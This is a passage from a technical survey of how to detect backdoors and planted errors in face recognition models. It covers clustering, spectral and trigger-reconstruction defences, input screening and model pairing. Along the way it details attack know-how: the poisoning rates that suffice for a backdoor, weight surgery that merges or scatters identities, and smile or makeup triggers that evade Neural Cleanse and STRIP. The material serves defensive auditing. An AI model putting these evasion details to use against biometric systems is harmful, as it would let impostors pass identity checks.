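Applying the indicators to the embedding layer would not solve this problem, because its rows correspond to the 512 numbers of the embedding, not to people. Weight surgery subtracts a multiple of the same list of weights from every row. If the removed direction is spread evenly over the embedding, each row changes by about 4%, so no single row stands out.

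### Building a collection with targeted errors

DFBScanner's benchmark contained only backdoors with triggers, like TrojAI's, and at most 200 classes. A classifier meant to find targeted errors would need different examples, which weight surgery could produce quickly. Each of TrojAI's simpler image models took 5 to 10 hours to train on a powerful graphics processor, whereas an edit to the last layer takes almost no time. Researchers could make thousands of altered copies from a few dozen clean extractors.

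Anyone training such a classifier would have to keep all copies of an extractor in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the classifier could score well by recognising extractors it had already seen. They would also need varied alterations, because a classifier trained only on basic weight surgery would probably learn to detect the missing direction, which the rank test already finds. A more useful collection would include edits that pass the rank test and models altered by further training, such as those that Öztürk and colleagues made to forget 1,000 people. TrojAI's results suggest holding back at least one kind of alteration for the final test, since success on familiar kinds did not reliably carry over to new ones.

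## Analysing activations and training data

A model's activations change with each image it processes, while its weights stay fixed. Each layer of FaceNet turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, and the last linear layer receives 1,792 of them. Early layers respond mostly to edges and patches of colour, and later layers respond mostly to the features that distinguish people. If a model gives two images the same label for different reasons, the activations they produce often differ.

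This difference can expose poisoned training images. Most of the methods below need those images, so they are more useful to a developer who trained the model on photographs collected from the web than to a buyer whose supplier may have deleted the poisoned images.

### Splitting each class in two

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, give the example of a traffic-sign classifier that learns from stop signs with a sticky note on them and the label "speed limit". The trained model recognises a real speed limit sign by its usual features. It gives a poisoned image the same label because of the features of a stop sign together with the note. Activation clustering looks for such a split within each class:

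1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training image through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the activations by the class the network chose.
4. Shorten each list of activations to about ten numbers.
5. Divide each class into two groups with k-means, which assigns every image to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
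6. Decide whether one of the groups is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means divides even a clean class in two. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to make the decision, the simplest of which is to compare the groups' sizes. Clean classes usually split roughly in half, and at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poisoned images split 85 to 15.

A second method uses the silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. The clean classes all scored 0.11 or less, but so did two of the ten poisoned classes.

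The most reliable way to tell whether a group was poisoned was to train a new network without it and use that network to classify the images left out. The new network mostly gives clean images their training label and poisoned images the label of the class they came from. Chen and colleagues divided the number of images that received their training label by the number that received the most common other label. This ratio was at least 3.5 for clean groups and at most 0.13 for poisoned ones. The drawback is that the method requires training another network.

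When 10% of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned, clustering the activations into two groups separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method also worked when the researchers combined the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class. This matters for face recognition because photographs of one person may also vary widely, showing very different ages and hairstyles.

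### Scoring images along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each image instead of dividing the class. For each class, the auditor subtracts the average activations r̄ from the activations rᵢ of every image i. The auditor then finds the direction v in which the results vary most, the top singular direction, and computes:

τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

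The auditor removes the highest-scoring images and retrains the model. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the auditor considers plausible.

For example, suppose a class has four clean images with activations (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and one poisoned image with activation (10, 0). The average is (2, 0), and after it is subtracted, the activations vary most in the first number. Squaring that number gives scores of 4, 4, 1 and 9 for the clean images and 64 for the poisoned image.

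The method works because a poisoned group with a different average stretches the class along the line between the two averages. Let ε be the poisoned share, μ₁ and μ₂ the averages of the clean and poisoned images, and σ² a limit on the variance of each group in any direction. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the groups almost completely if:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Halving the poisoned share therefore doubles the squared distance that the proof requires.

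The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles with 5,000 training images per class. In eight main settings, they added 500 poisoned images to one class, and the removal step left between zero and seven of them. With 250 poisoned images, it left between zero and 57. Even in the worst case, the retrained model made the attacker's error on 2.0% of images with the trigger, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data.

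Spectral signatures can fail when poisoned images resemble the class they are meant to corrupt. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned without a visible trigger. The defence selected 135 images for removal, but for most pairs of classes none of these was poisoned, even though the researchers had specified which class to examine. The activations of clean and poisoned images hardly differed.

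According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), activations also separate poorly when the trigger is as small as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image. However, Tran and colleagues removed most poisoned images in tests that included single-pixel triggers, so detection also depends on the method and the number of poisoned images.

### Testing what a group has in common

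K-means works badly when one group is much larger than the other. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) therefore introduces CCA-UD, a defence that groups images with density-based clustering instead, then tests each group's effect on the model. The same researchers also built the master face backdoor that responds to the attacker's own face.

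CCA-UD first reduces each image's activations to two numbers. It then groups images that lie close together, and each group must have at least 20 images within a fixed distance of a central one. A class can have any number of groups, and images far from all of them count as outliers.

For each group, the auditor averages the full activations and subtracts the average for trusted images of the same class. The difference is small if the group is clean, but should contain the trigger's contribution if it is poisoned. The auditor adds this difference to the activations of trusted images from other classes and measures the share that the model now assigns to the suspect class. A high share means the group is poisoned.

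Suppose the third of three activations responds only to the trigger. The activations average (4, 1, 0) for trusted images of the suspect class and (4, 1, 6) for a suspicious group, so the difference is (0, 0, 6). Adding this difference to the activations of an image from another class, (1, 5, 0), gives (1, 5, 6). If the model then assigns that image to the suspect class, and the same happens for most other images, the group is poisoned.

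The table shows the share of poisoned images that each method found when the images were handwritten digits and the trigger was a small square. Guo and colleagues set the threshold for CCA-UD so that it would wrongly flag about 5% of clean images.

| Poisoned share of the class | Found by activation clustering | Found by CCA-UD |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0% | 90.8% |
| 5% | 9.9% | 98.9% |
| 9.6% | 39.5% | 99.9% |
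| 18.6% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 35.9% | 0% | 100% |
| 55% | 0% | 100% |

When 35.9% of the images were poisoned, activation clustering still separated them from the clean images almost perfectly, but the smaller group was too large to fall below the size threshold. At 55%, the poisoned images were the majority, so the method treated the clean ones as suspicious.

CCA-UD also found 96.5% of poisoned traffic signs and all poisoned pictures of clothing. Guo and colleagues report that it was effective on YouTubeFace, a collection of faces from videos, with a model that identified each face from a fixed list of people. CCA-UD needs the poisoned training data, white-box access and, unlike activation clustering, some trusted images of every class.

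### Thousands of people with few images each

The digit, clothing and CIFAR-10 tests had ten classes with thousands of images each. Face datasets have many more classes, one per person, and far fewer images in each. CASIA-WebFace averages about 47 images per person and MS-Celeb-1M about 100.

With its published settings, CCA-UD could not form a group for anyone with fewer than 20 images, so it would treat all of that person's images as outliers and count them as poisoned. A developer could lower this minimum, but would still need trusted photographs of every person in the collection.

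Spectral signatures have a similar problem. After centring, 47 images can vary in at most 46 directions, and the strongest direction may come from a few profile views or blurred pictures. Tran and colleagues' finite-sample guarantee requires the number of images n to grow in proportion to d log n / ε, where d is the number of activations and ε is the poisoned share. For 512 activations and a poisoned share of 5%, this comes to about 120,000 images per person if the unspecified constant is 1. The method can work with far fewer images than that, but 47 is very few.

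Face collections are also uneven, since celebrities have many more photographs than other people. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, measured how uneven class sizes affect activation clustering on handwritten digits. When the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, the method detected 61.8% of poisoned images. It detected 31.5% at a ratio of 100 and 0.1% at a ratio of 200.

Lin and colleagues detect poisoned images without comparisons within a class. Their method adds random noise to one image several times and measures how much the model's class probabilities change, since these probabilities change less for poisoned images. A developer could apply it while the extractor still has its classification layer, but the published tests did not use faces.

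### How many poisoned images a face backdoor needs

Le Roux and colleagues varied the share of poisoned images in the training data of a face extractor. Their all-to-one backdoor used a small patch as its trigger, and the attacker relabelled every poisoned image as the same person. The table gives the range of attack success rates over seven test sets.

| Poisoned share of all training images | Attack success rate |
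|---|---|
| 0.5% to 5% | 99.9% to 100% |
| 0.1% | 96.1% to 99.3% |
| 0.05% | 99.5% to 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% to 4.2% |

The researchers attribute the sudden drop to how often the model sees a poisoned image during training. The model adjusted its weights after each batch of 1,024 images. When 0.05% of the images are poisoned, about half the batches contain one, compared with only about one in ten at 0.01%. At the lower rate, the model seems to lose what it learned from one poisoned image before the next arrives. The drop occurs somewhere between the two rates, and a different batch size could change where.

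In a collection of ten million images of 100,000 people, even a 0.05% poisoning rate amounts to 5,000 images. If these were all added to one person's 100 or so genuine images, about 98% of that person's images would be poisoned. Activation clustering assumes that the poisoned group is the smaller one, so even if it separated the two groups correctly, it would flag the genuine images.

Counting the images per person would reveal this attack, because one person would have about 50 times as many as usual. Le Roux and colleagues recommend large datasets with many people and a limit on the number of images per person. In the same example, a limit of 500 would keep the poisoned share for any one person to at most 0.005%, half the rate at which the backdoor failed. The limit would not stop poisoning spread over many people, and the failed master face attacks with shuffled labels show that such poisoning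 can also create an all-to-one backdoor.

### Removing the people a model learns fastest

Le Roux and colleagues also noticed that a model trained from scratch usually learns poisoned faces faster than ordinary ones. Their defence, Early Identity Pruning, uses this difference during training. While the extractor still has its classification layer, the developer records how often it classifies each person's images correctly. Every 500 batches, the developer deletes the images of the person with the highest accuracy from the training data and restarts the count, until ten people have been removed.

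The defence removed the poisoned identity early in training for all five network architectures, and the attack success rate was zero after batch 3,000. Nine of the ten identities it deleted were not poisoned, but losing ten out of 100,000 has little effect on the data, and the finished models performed about as well as normally trained ones.

The researchers suggest that the trigger is easier to learn than the fine details of a face. The number of images may be another reason, since at a poisoned share of 0.05% the poisoned identity has about 50 times as many images as a typical person. The defence might therefore work less well against a backdoor whose target has no more images than anyone else.

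Early Identity Pruning always deletes ten people's images, even from clean data, so a deletion is not evidence of tampering. A developer who wants evidence can look through the deleted images for a common pattern. A buyer cannot use the method on a finished model.

### Looking for a trigger without the training data

Some methods need only the finished model and a few clean images. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) improves several detectors that score every class and flag an outlier. One is MM-BD, which searches for an artificial image that makes the model choose a given class by the widest margin. A backdoor's target class should allow an unusually wide margin, but a clean class with very distinctive features may too.

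Class subspace orthogonalization removes the contribution of those ordinary features. Suppose a simplified model has two activations, where the first responds to the ordinary features of each class and the second responds to a trigger. A clean class has weights (5, 0) and the backdoor's target class has weights (3, 2). The highest score that an input of length 1 can reach is the length of the weights, which is 5 for the clean class and √13, or about 3.6, for the target class, so the clean class looks more suspicious. Restricting the search to directions perpendicular to the ordinary features changes the highest scores to 0 and 2, so the target class looks more suspicious.

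In a real network, the auditor first uses about ten clean images of a class to find which activations the model relies on to recognise it. The auditor then repeats the search with a penalty on any artificial image whose activations resemble those ordinary features. Yang and colleagues tested this on ten clean models and ten backdoored models for each attack, with five runs per model. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results.

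| Models | Correct results, MM-BD | Correct results, with orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86% | 96% |
| Small patch, works on any class | 82% | 92% |
| Small patch, works on one class | 66% | 96% |
| Small patch, works on one class, with extra training to stop it working on others | 40% | 70% |
| Slight warping of the image, works on one class | 0% | 20% |

A result for a backdoored model counted as correct only if the detector also named the target class. The researchers used some of the lowest poisoning rates at which the attacks still worked, which makes detection harder. They also tried to defeat their own method with a trigger made from parts of a dog's face and "dog" as the target class, but detection remained at 90% or higher.

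The method needs class scores, which a deployed face extractor does not output. For the public FaceNet model with 8,631 people in its classification layer, the auditor would need about 86,000 clean images and a separate search for each person. Even then, the method would not find a targeted error, because it searches for a trigger that pushes other images towards one class and a targeted error has no trigger.

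### An error made only in the last layer

Clustering methods depend on poisoned images forming a separate group in the activations. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined models that respond to trigger-like patterns even though nobody poisoned their training data. The silhouette scores of clean image sets overlapped with those of sets containing these patterns, and many clean sets scored higher.

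Weight surgery leaves even less for these methods to detect. Zehavi and colleagues' attack adds no poisoned images to the training data and does not change the activations before the last layer.

Clustering the final embeddings would not help either, even if the training data included the target of a shattered class. That person's embeddings would point in all directions, so k-means would probably divide them into two groups of similar size with a low silhouette score. In activation clustering, both results count as signs of a clean class.

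An auditor with photographs of the targeted person can instead compare the model's activations just before and after the last layer. If the model was edited, the photographs should still cluster before that layer and scatter only after it. This is an inference from how the edit works, and no published experiment has measured how reliably the comparison reveals an edit.

The auditor could take ten photographs of a person from separate occasions and compute the average similarity over the 45 possible pairs, both before and after the last layer. All faces may have some activations in common, so the auditor should first subtract the average activations of many people. Repeating the calculation for a hundred other people shows how much similarity normally changes across the last layer. If a person's average similarity is typical before the last layer but far below everyone else's after it, that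 case deserves closer examination.

Shortened embeddings are another sign. Face recognition software usually divides each embedding by its length before a comparison, but an auditor with white-box access can record the length first. If photographs of the target had a similarity of 0.70 in the original model, removing the target's direction should shrink their embeddings to √0.30, or about 55%, of their former length, while an unrelated person's embeddings should keep about 99.9% of theirs. This too is an inference from the geometry, not an experimental result.

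Poor photographs also tend to produce short embeddings, so the auditor should compare pictures of similar quality. Checking the activations before the last layer can help, because blurred or badly lit photographs should cluster poorly there too. The table shows the pattern to expect from each explanation, using the same similarity of 0.70.

| Explanation | Images before the last layer | Final embeddings | Length before normalisation |
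|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person, good photographs | Cluster tightly | Cluster tightly | Normal |
| Shattered class by weight surgery | Cluster tightly | Scatter | About 55% of the original |
| Poor photographs | Cluster loosely | Cluster loosely | Often short |
| Two people's photographs under one name | Form two clusters | Form two clusters | Normal |
| Merged classes by weight surgery, photographs of both people | Form two clusters | Form one wide cluster | About 81% of the original |

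In this example, if the attacker also stretches the embedding space after merging two people, those two people's embeddings return to their original length, so only the comparison between layers would still reveal the edit.

A model's last layer can also lose information about someone by accident, if the activations that distinguish that person contribute little to the embedding. The auditor can look for such cases among the hundred other people, or run the same photographs through a second model.

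The comparison is less useful for changes made elsewhere in the network. Dumford and Scheirer altered the first layer, which affects every later activation and leaves no unaffected layer to compare with. Öztürk and colleagues trained a model further to make it forget someone, which may scatter that person's images several layers before the output. Checking each later layer could locate the change, but this would not work in the early layers, where even a clean model does not yet group images by person.

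Both signs require photographs of the affected person. An auditor who holds the training data can compute the signs for everyone in it in one pass through the images, but an attacker can choose someone who was never in it. For anyone else, the auditor must first obtain several photographs, and measuring the FNMR directly is then simpler. Comparing the layers is most useful after that measurement has shown a high FNMR for someone, because it can help to distinguish an edited last layer from a face that the model has always recognised poorly.

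## Searching for hidden triggers

If a trigger works on anyone's face, one small change to any photograph is enough to make the model identify the face as a particular person's. Trigger reconstruction searches for such a change. It needs white-box access and some clean photographs but, unlike most activation methods, no poisoned ones. Input screening instead checks each photograph as it arrives, so it can catch a trigger only when someone uses it.

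### Finding the smallest pattern

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed searching for the smallest change that makes a classifier give every image the same label. Making a clean face model identify everyone as one chosen person takes a large change, such as covering each face with that person's picture. If the model has a backdoor that responds to a small white square, the search should find a change about as small as the square.

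Each candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern replaces the original image x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The mask value is between 0 and 1 at each pixel. If a pixel has brightness 200, the pattern has brightness 0 and the mask is 0.25, the new brightness is 0.75 × 200 = 150. For a suspected target person t, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise this quantity, averaged over the clean images:

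ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

Here f(x′) is the model's prediction for the changed image, and ℓ is large when the model does not choose t. The sum of all the mask values, |m|, measures the size of the change, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises it. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the model still classified more than 99% of the changed images as t.

The auditor repeats the search for every person on the model's list and looks for an abnormally small mask. The outlier score, called the anomaly index, is:

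index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes are normally distributed. The auditor flags anyone whose mask is smaller than the median and has an index above 2.

For example, suppose the masks for seven people have sizes 30, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 120. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 70, 10, 5, 0, 5, 10 and 20, so the MAD is 10. The smallest mask has an index of 70/(1.4826 × 10), or 4.7, while the next smallest has an index of 0.7. The auditor would flag the person with the smallest mask as the likely target of a backdoor.

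### How well the search worked on faces

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, four of which recognised faces from a fixed list. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean counterparts were all below 2. The table shows the face models. Sizes are sums of mask values, so a solid square of 5 by 5 pixels has size 25.

| Face model | People on the list | Size of the attacker's trigger | Size of the reconstructed trigger | People wrongly flagged |
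|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 23 | 23 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171 | 0 |
| VGG-Face, square trigger | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 | 1 |
| VGG-Face, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 | 0 |

The reconstructed triggers worked at least as well as the originals but didn't always resemble them. In the two VGG-Face models, the reconstructed triggers were less than a sixth of the original size and appeared in a different part of the image. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the reconstructed pattern shows what the attacker plans to wear.

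A reconstructed trigger is still useful for repair. Wang and colleagues briefly retrained each model on correctly labeled images that carried the reconstructed trigger, which cut the attack success rate to 6.7% or less. When they planted nine triggers for the same target in a traffic-sign model, one search found only one of them. After three rounds of searching and retraining, each of the nine worked less than 5% of the time. An auditor who finds one trigger should therefore repair the model and search again.

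The method can also miss large triggers, because a larger trigger produces a larger reconstructed mask, which eventually looks normal. The largest trigger it detected covered 39% of the image for YouTube Face but only 18% for handwritten digits. Wang and colleagues explain that models with more classes usually need larger changes to move every image into a clean class, so larger triggers can still be detected.

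### Counting the searches

For the YouTube Face model, each search took 14.6 seconds on one graphics processor, and the whole list took 5.2 hours. A one-to-one backdoor requires many more searches because its trigger works for only one impostor. The auditor has to search each ordered pair of impostor and victim, using only the impostor's photographs. With 10,000 people, there are 10,000 × 9,999, or about 100 million, pairs.

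| Search among 10,000 people | Number of searches | Time at 14.6 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one: every possible target | 10,000 | 41 hours |
| One-to-one: every ordered pair | 99,990,000 | 46 years |

A thousand processors of the same speed could search all the pairs in about 17 days. Larger models take longer, and Wang and colleagues report that a full search of a model with 2,622 people could take up to 17 days on its own. They saved about 75% of the time on YouTube Face by stopping every search early and then finishing only the most promising ones. For pairs, they suggest a divide-and-conquer search that would need about log N times as much computation as the all-to-one search, instead of N times as much, where N is the number of people. They left its evaluation to future work and tested the basic pair search only on handwritten digits, which have 90 ordered pairs.

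Testing more cases also produces more false alarms. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, the test would wrongly flag about 2.3% of clean cases, which is about 230 of 10,000 people or 2.3 million of 100 million pairs. Real mask sizes do not follow this distribution closely. The test flagged no one in the clean YouTube Face model, although a normal distribution would produce about 29 false alarms. Even so, an auditor would need a much stricter threshold for pairs, which might miss a weak backdoor.

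### Searching a model that outputs embeddings

Neural Cleanse needs a list of classes, which a deployed extractor doesn't have. *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) describes a backdoor triggered by patterns of light on the face. The paper covers both recognition from a fixed list and verification, but it tests Neural Cleanse only on recognition because the method needs target labels. The triggers that Neural Cleanse reconstructed looked quite different from the light patterns. Repairing the model lowered the attack success rate, but the rate remained relatively high, and accuracy on other people fell.

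To adapt the search to an extractor E, the auditor can replace the class with an embedding c, such as the stored embedding of a possible victim. The quantity to minimise, again averaged over clean photographs, becomes:

1 − cos(E(x′), c) + λ|m|

The search succeeds when nearly all the changed photographs score above the match threshold against c. The auditor can then compare mask sizes across enrolled people as before. The search covers only victims whose embeddings the auditor has. A one-to-one search also needs photographs of the impostor, who may never have enrolled.

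Some all-to-one backdoors, such as the one that Le Roux and colleagues studied, have no victim in the database and only make people who wear the trigger match each other. The auditor can look for this with a single search for a small pattern that makes photographs of different people match:

1 − cos(E(x′₁), E(x′₂)) + λ|m|

Here x′₁ and x′₂ are photographs of two different people with the same candidate trigger added. The size penalty is essential because a pattern that covers the whole image makes any two photographs identical. The search produces only one mask, with no masks for other people to compare it with, so the auditor would have to run the same search on several clean extractors to learn what size is normal.

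Both formulas follow from Wang and colleagues' objective, but the Neural Cleanse experiments described here used only models with a class list. It is therefore an open question how small a pattern could be and still fool a clean extractor at a border gate's strict threshold.

### Looking for objects a person could wear

A reconstructed pattern often looks like coloured noise, which no one could wear. Raj and colleagues therefore added a second stage. The first stage resembles Neural Cleanse, but its penalty also favours patterns with few edges. The second stage compares the pattern with pictures of real objects, such as hats, sunglasses, masks, bow ties and false moustaches. For each object, the software finds the position and size that best match the pattern, pastes the object onto clean faces and measures how often the model identifies the faces as the target person.

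The researchers trained 50 models with one trigger each and 10 models that responded only to two objects worn together. All the models recognised 1,283 people from a fixed list. The auditor's collection contained objects similar but not identical to the attacker's, such as a different pair of red sunglasses. The table compares the method with trying every object at many positions and sizes. "Correct object" means an object of the right type and colour was among the five best candidates.

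| Backdoor and auditor's collection | Correct object, two-stage search | Correct object, trying everything | Average success of the object found, two-stage search | Average success, trying everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger, 50 accessories | 74% | 56% | 94% | 91% |
| One trigger, 151 objects | 68% | 38% | 96% | 90% |
| Two triggers together | 20% | 0% | 89% | 49% |

The search often found an object that worked as a trigger but wasn't the one the attacker had chosen. Raj and colleagues explain that training a model to respond to one accessory can accidentally make it respond to others. Finding one of these others still helps an auditor, because any accessory that makes the model identify most people as the same person is a security problem.

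These results are for an auditor who already knows that the model has a backdoor and which person it targets. Detecting whether a model had a backdoor was harder. On 10 clean and 10 backdoored models, the method had an area under the curve of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing. When it flagged every model whose best object had a success rate of at least 80%, it flagged 94% of the backdoored models, averaged over repeated runs, and half of the clean ones. At these rates, if one model in 100 had a backdoor, only about 2% of the flagged models would be backdoored.

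Raj and colleagues suggest that the false alarms reveal accidental weaknesses in clean models. If so, the weaknesses are worth fixing, but the test cannot distinguish a planted backdoor from an accidental weakness. The search also depends on the auditor's collection. If the attacker chose an unusual brooch and the collection has nothing like it, the second stage may find no match.

### Screening photographs for triggers

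Input screening looks for a trigger in each new photograph. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that blends the photograph with many others and checks whether the model's answer changes. Blending an ordinary image with 100 random ones should produce many different answers. If the image contains a trigger that controls the answer, the model should still assign most of the blends to the target class.

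The method measures this variation with entropy. If yᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i for one blended image, the entropy of that image is:

H = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

STRIP averages the entropy H over all the blends. A prediction that gives four people a probability of 25% each has an entropy of 2, while one that gives one person 99% and another 1% has an entropy of about 0.08. The operator measures the entropy of clean images and sets a threshold that wrongly rejects, for example, 1% of them.

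At a 1% false alarm rate, STRIP missed 1.85% of handwritten digits with a small square trigger and none of the triggered images of everyday objects or traffic signs tested. It needs only the model's class probabilities, so a customer with black-box access could use it if the service returns them. At an airport, however, the same false alarm rate would stop 1,000 of every 100,000 honest travellers.

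Gao and colleagues did not test STRIP on faces, and they note that it appears ineffective against triggers that work only on chosen classes. A one-to-one backdoor is an extreme case of this because it needs both the trigger and the impostor's face, and blending in other faces may hide the impostor's features. To use STRIP on an extractor, the operator would also have to replace entropy with another measure, such as how similar the blended images' embeddings are.

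A newer approach uses vision-language models, which can describe pictures in words, to inspect the photographs. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) gave each image to five of these models and prompted them to look for stickers, unnatural makeup, digitally inserted glasses and other suspicious details. The system treated an image as poisoned if at least three models flagged it.

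The researchers tested 100 images from each of two face collections, PubFig and LFW. The majority vote caught all 27 poisoned images but wrongly flagged 5 of the 90 clean PubFig images and 1 of the 83 clean LFW images. With so few poisoned images, the true miss rate could still be about 10%. The individual models varied widely in accuracy. On PubFig, GPT-4.1 made no mistakes, while Claude Sonnet 4 missed 3 of the 10 poisoned images and flagged 43 of the 90 clean ones.

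This check examines only the photograph, so a flagged picture is not evidence that the face recognition model has a backdoor. It may also miss triggers that are real objects, such as sunglasses the person is wearing, because they do not look digitally inserted. A system that flagged all sunglasses would stop many honest people.

After detecting a poisoned image, Wahida and colleagues' system neutralises the trigger by adding calculated noise step by step until a classifier gives the correct name. This worked for every poisoned image. However, the calculation uses the person's true identity and a classifier trained only on clean data. The operator of a passport gate does not know a traveller's true identity, and an operator who had a clean classifier could use it instead of the suspect model.

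The noise was also strong, with the largest change to any pixel averaging 22% of the full brightness range for PubFig and 33% for LFW. Changes that large could probably shift the model's prediction towards almost any name, so the success rate does not prove that the noise removed the trigger.

*Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier system by an overlapping team. The system trained a dedicated classifier to recognise poisoned images and added random noise to them. It reduced the attack success rate to at most 20% and lowered accuracy by up to 2.4%.

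### Smiles, ageing filters and makeup

*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports that four defences (Neural Cleanse, STRIP and two activation methods) all failed to perform as expected on face models with ordinary accessories as physical triggers. Changes to the face itself are even harder to find because they have no fixed shape or position.

*FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) used two kinds of facial change as triggers. The first kind came from filters in the phone app FaceApp, which made a person look older or younger, or added make-up or a smile. The filters altered 78% to 88% of the image, but the results still looked natural. The second kind consisted of real expressions, such as a smile or raised eyebrows. A smile is harder for a border officer to rule out than sunglasses, which the officer can ask a traveller to remove.

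The table gives attack success at the higher of the two poisoning rates tested. The last column gives the success rate of the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for the true target.

| Trigger | Attack success | Caught by STRIP | Target named by Neural Cleanse | Success of reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old-age filter | 85% | 0% | Wrong | 0% |
| Young-age filter | 95% | 0% | Wrong | 0% |
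| Makeup filter | 68% | 0% | Wrong | 0% |
| Smile filter | 89% | 0% | Wrong | 0% |
| Real smile | 90% | 0% | Wrong | 0% |
| Raised eyebrows | 70% | 20% | Correct | 10% |
| Narrowed eyes | 60% | 20% | Wrong | 50% |
| Slightly open mouth | 80% | 30% | Wrong | 10% |

The filters are not a fair test of size alone, because those four backdoors were also one-to-one and the standard versions of both defences look for triggers that work on everyone. The real expressions are a better test because those backdoors were all-to-one. But each model recognised only ten people, the researchers measured success on ten images, and a third to a half of the training images were poisoned. The percentages are therefore rough, and the attack might not work on a large dataset.

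The size penalty only partly explains why the search fails. A faint change can cover most of a face and still have a small mask, since a mask value of 0.1 over 80% of the pixels adds up to only 8% of the image. The greater difficulty is that Neural Cleanse applies one fixed pattern to every photograph. A smile changes different pixels on each face, so no single overlay can make everyone smile. Wang, Mei and colleagues make the same criticism in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, where they argue that earlier searches assume a static pattern and miss triggers such as a change of image style.

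Makeup can be an even more reliable trigger. In *MakeupAttack*, Sun, Jing and colleagues (2024) trained models to respond to subtle digital makeup that adapts to each face. On average, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on PubFig and 99.8% on the larger VGGFace2 collection, while accuracy on images without the trigger stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the clean models' average. No STRIP threshold separated images with the makeup from ordinary ones.

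An auditor can still test such triggers directly. The auditor could photograph 50 volunteers with neutral faces, smiles and several styles of makeup, then compare the false match rate (FMR) for each condition. If different people match each other far more often when they smile, the model may have an all-to-one backdoor. The auditor must guess the kind of change, but not its exact pixels. The test would miss a one-to-one backdoor unless the impostor was among the volunteers.

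### When an ordinary face is the only cue

All these attacks require someone to wear, show or do something, so the auditor has a change to search for, even if Neural Cleanse searches for the wrong kind. A targeted error can occur without any such change. Wang and colleagues exclude these errors from their definition of a backdoor, giving the example of a model that has learned to label a picture of Barack Obama as Bill Gates.

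The smallest-pattern assumption fails for merged classes. Suppose a model matches one impostor with one victim, and the auditor searches for a pattern that makes the model match 200 different people with the victim. At most one of the 200 is the impostor, who already matches without a pattern. The others still need a large change, so the pattern has a normal size and the victim doesn't stand out.

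A search limited to that impostor's photographs would succeed immediately, with an empty mask. But an auditor who has those photographs can measure the FMR without a search, by comparing them with the victim's. Running 100 million pair searches to find an empty mask would be a very slow way to test accuracy for each person.

Zhu, Ning and colleagues describe a similar gap for attacks that make a classifier mislabel one or a few specific images without a trigger. They report that existing detectors fail on these attacks because the detectors depend on reconstructing a trigger or on the trigger's strong features.

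The search is even less suited to finding a shattered class. The model scatters the target's own photographs, so there is no compact region for a pattern to move other faces into. The search might return an unusually large mask for that person, but Neural Cleanse flags only small ones. An auditor could examine the large masks too, but people with distinctive faces may also produce them. None of these experiments tested the idea.

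## Comparing the model with a second one

A trigger search cannot detect a planted error that affects ordinary photographs, because the error has no trigger. The auditor can instead compare the model with a second face recognition model. If the two models match the same photograph to different people, at least one of them is wrong. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection on Open-Set Classification* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to check every photograph. The method needs only the embeddings from each model, so black-box access is enough if the service returns them. The auditor does not need training data or a guess about the trigger.

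### A map between two embedding spaces

The auditor can't compare embeddings from two models directly, because one embedding space may be a rotated copy of the other. Pairing therefore starts by learning a map from the embeddings of one model, called the probe model, to those of the other, called the reference model. Either of them may be the suspect. The map turns a probe embedding p into:

m = Wp + c

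Here W is a matrix, usually 512 by 512, and c is a list of 512 numbers. Training adjusts both to minimise this loss, averaged over many photographs:

loss = −cos(Wp + c, r)

The embedding r is the reference model's output for the same photograph. Once the map is trained, the score of a new photograph is the cosine, cos(Wp + c, r). The auditor flags photographs that score below a threshold.

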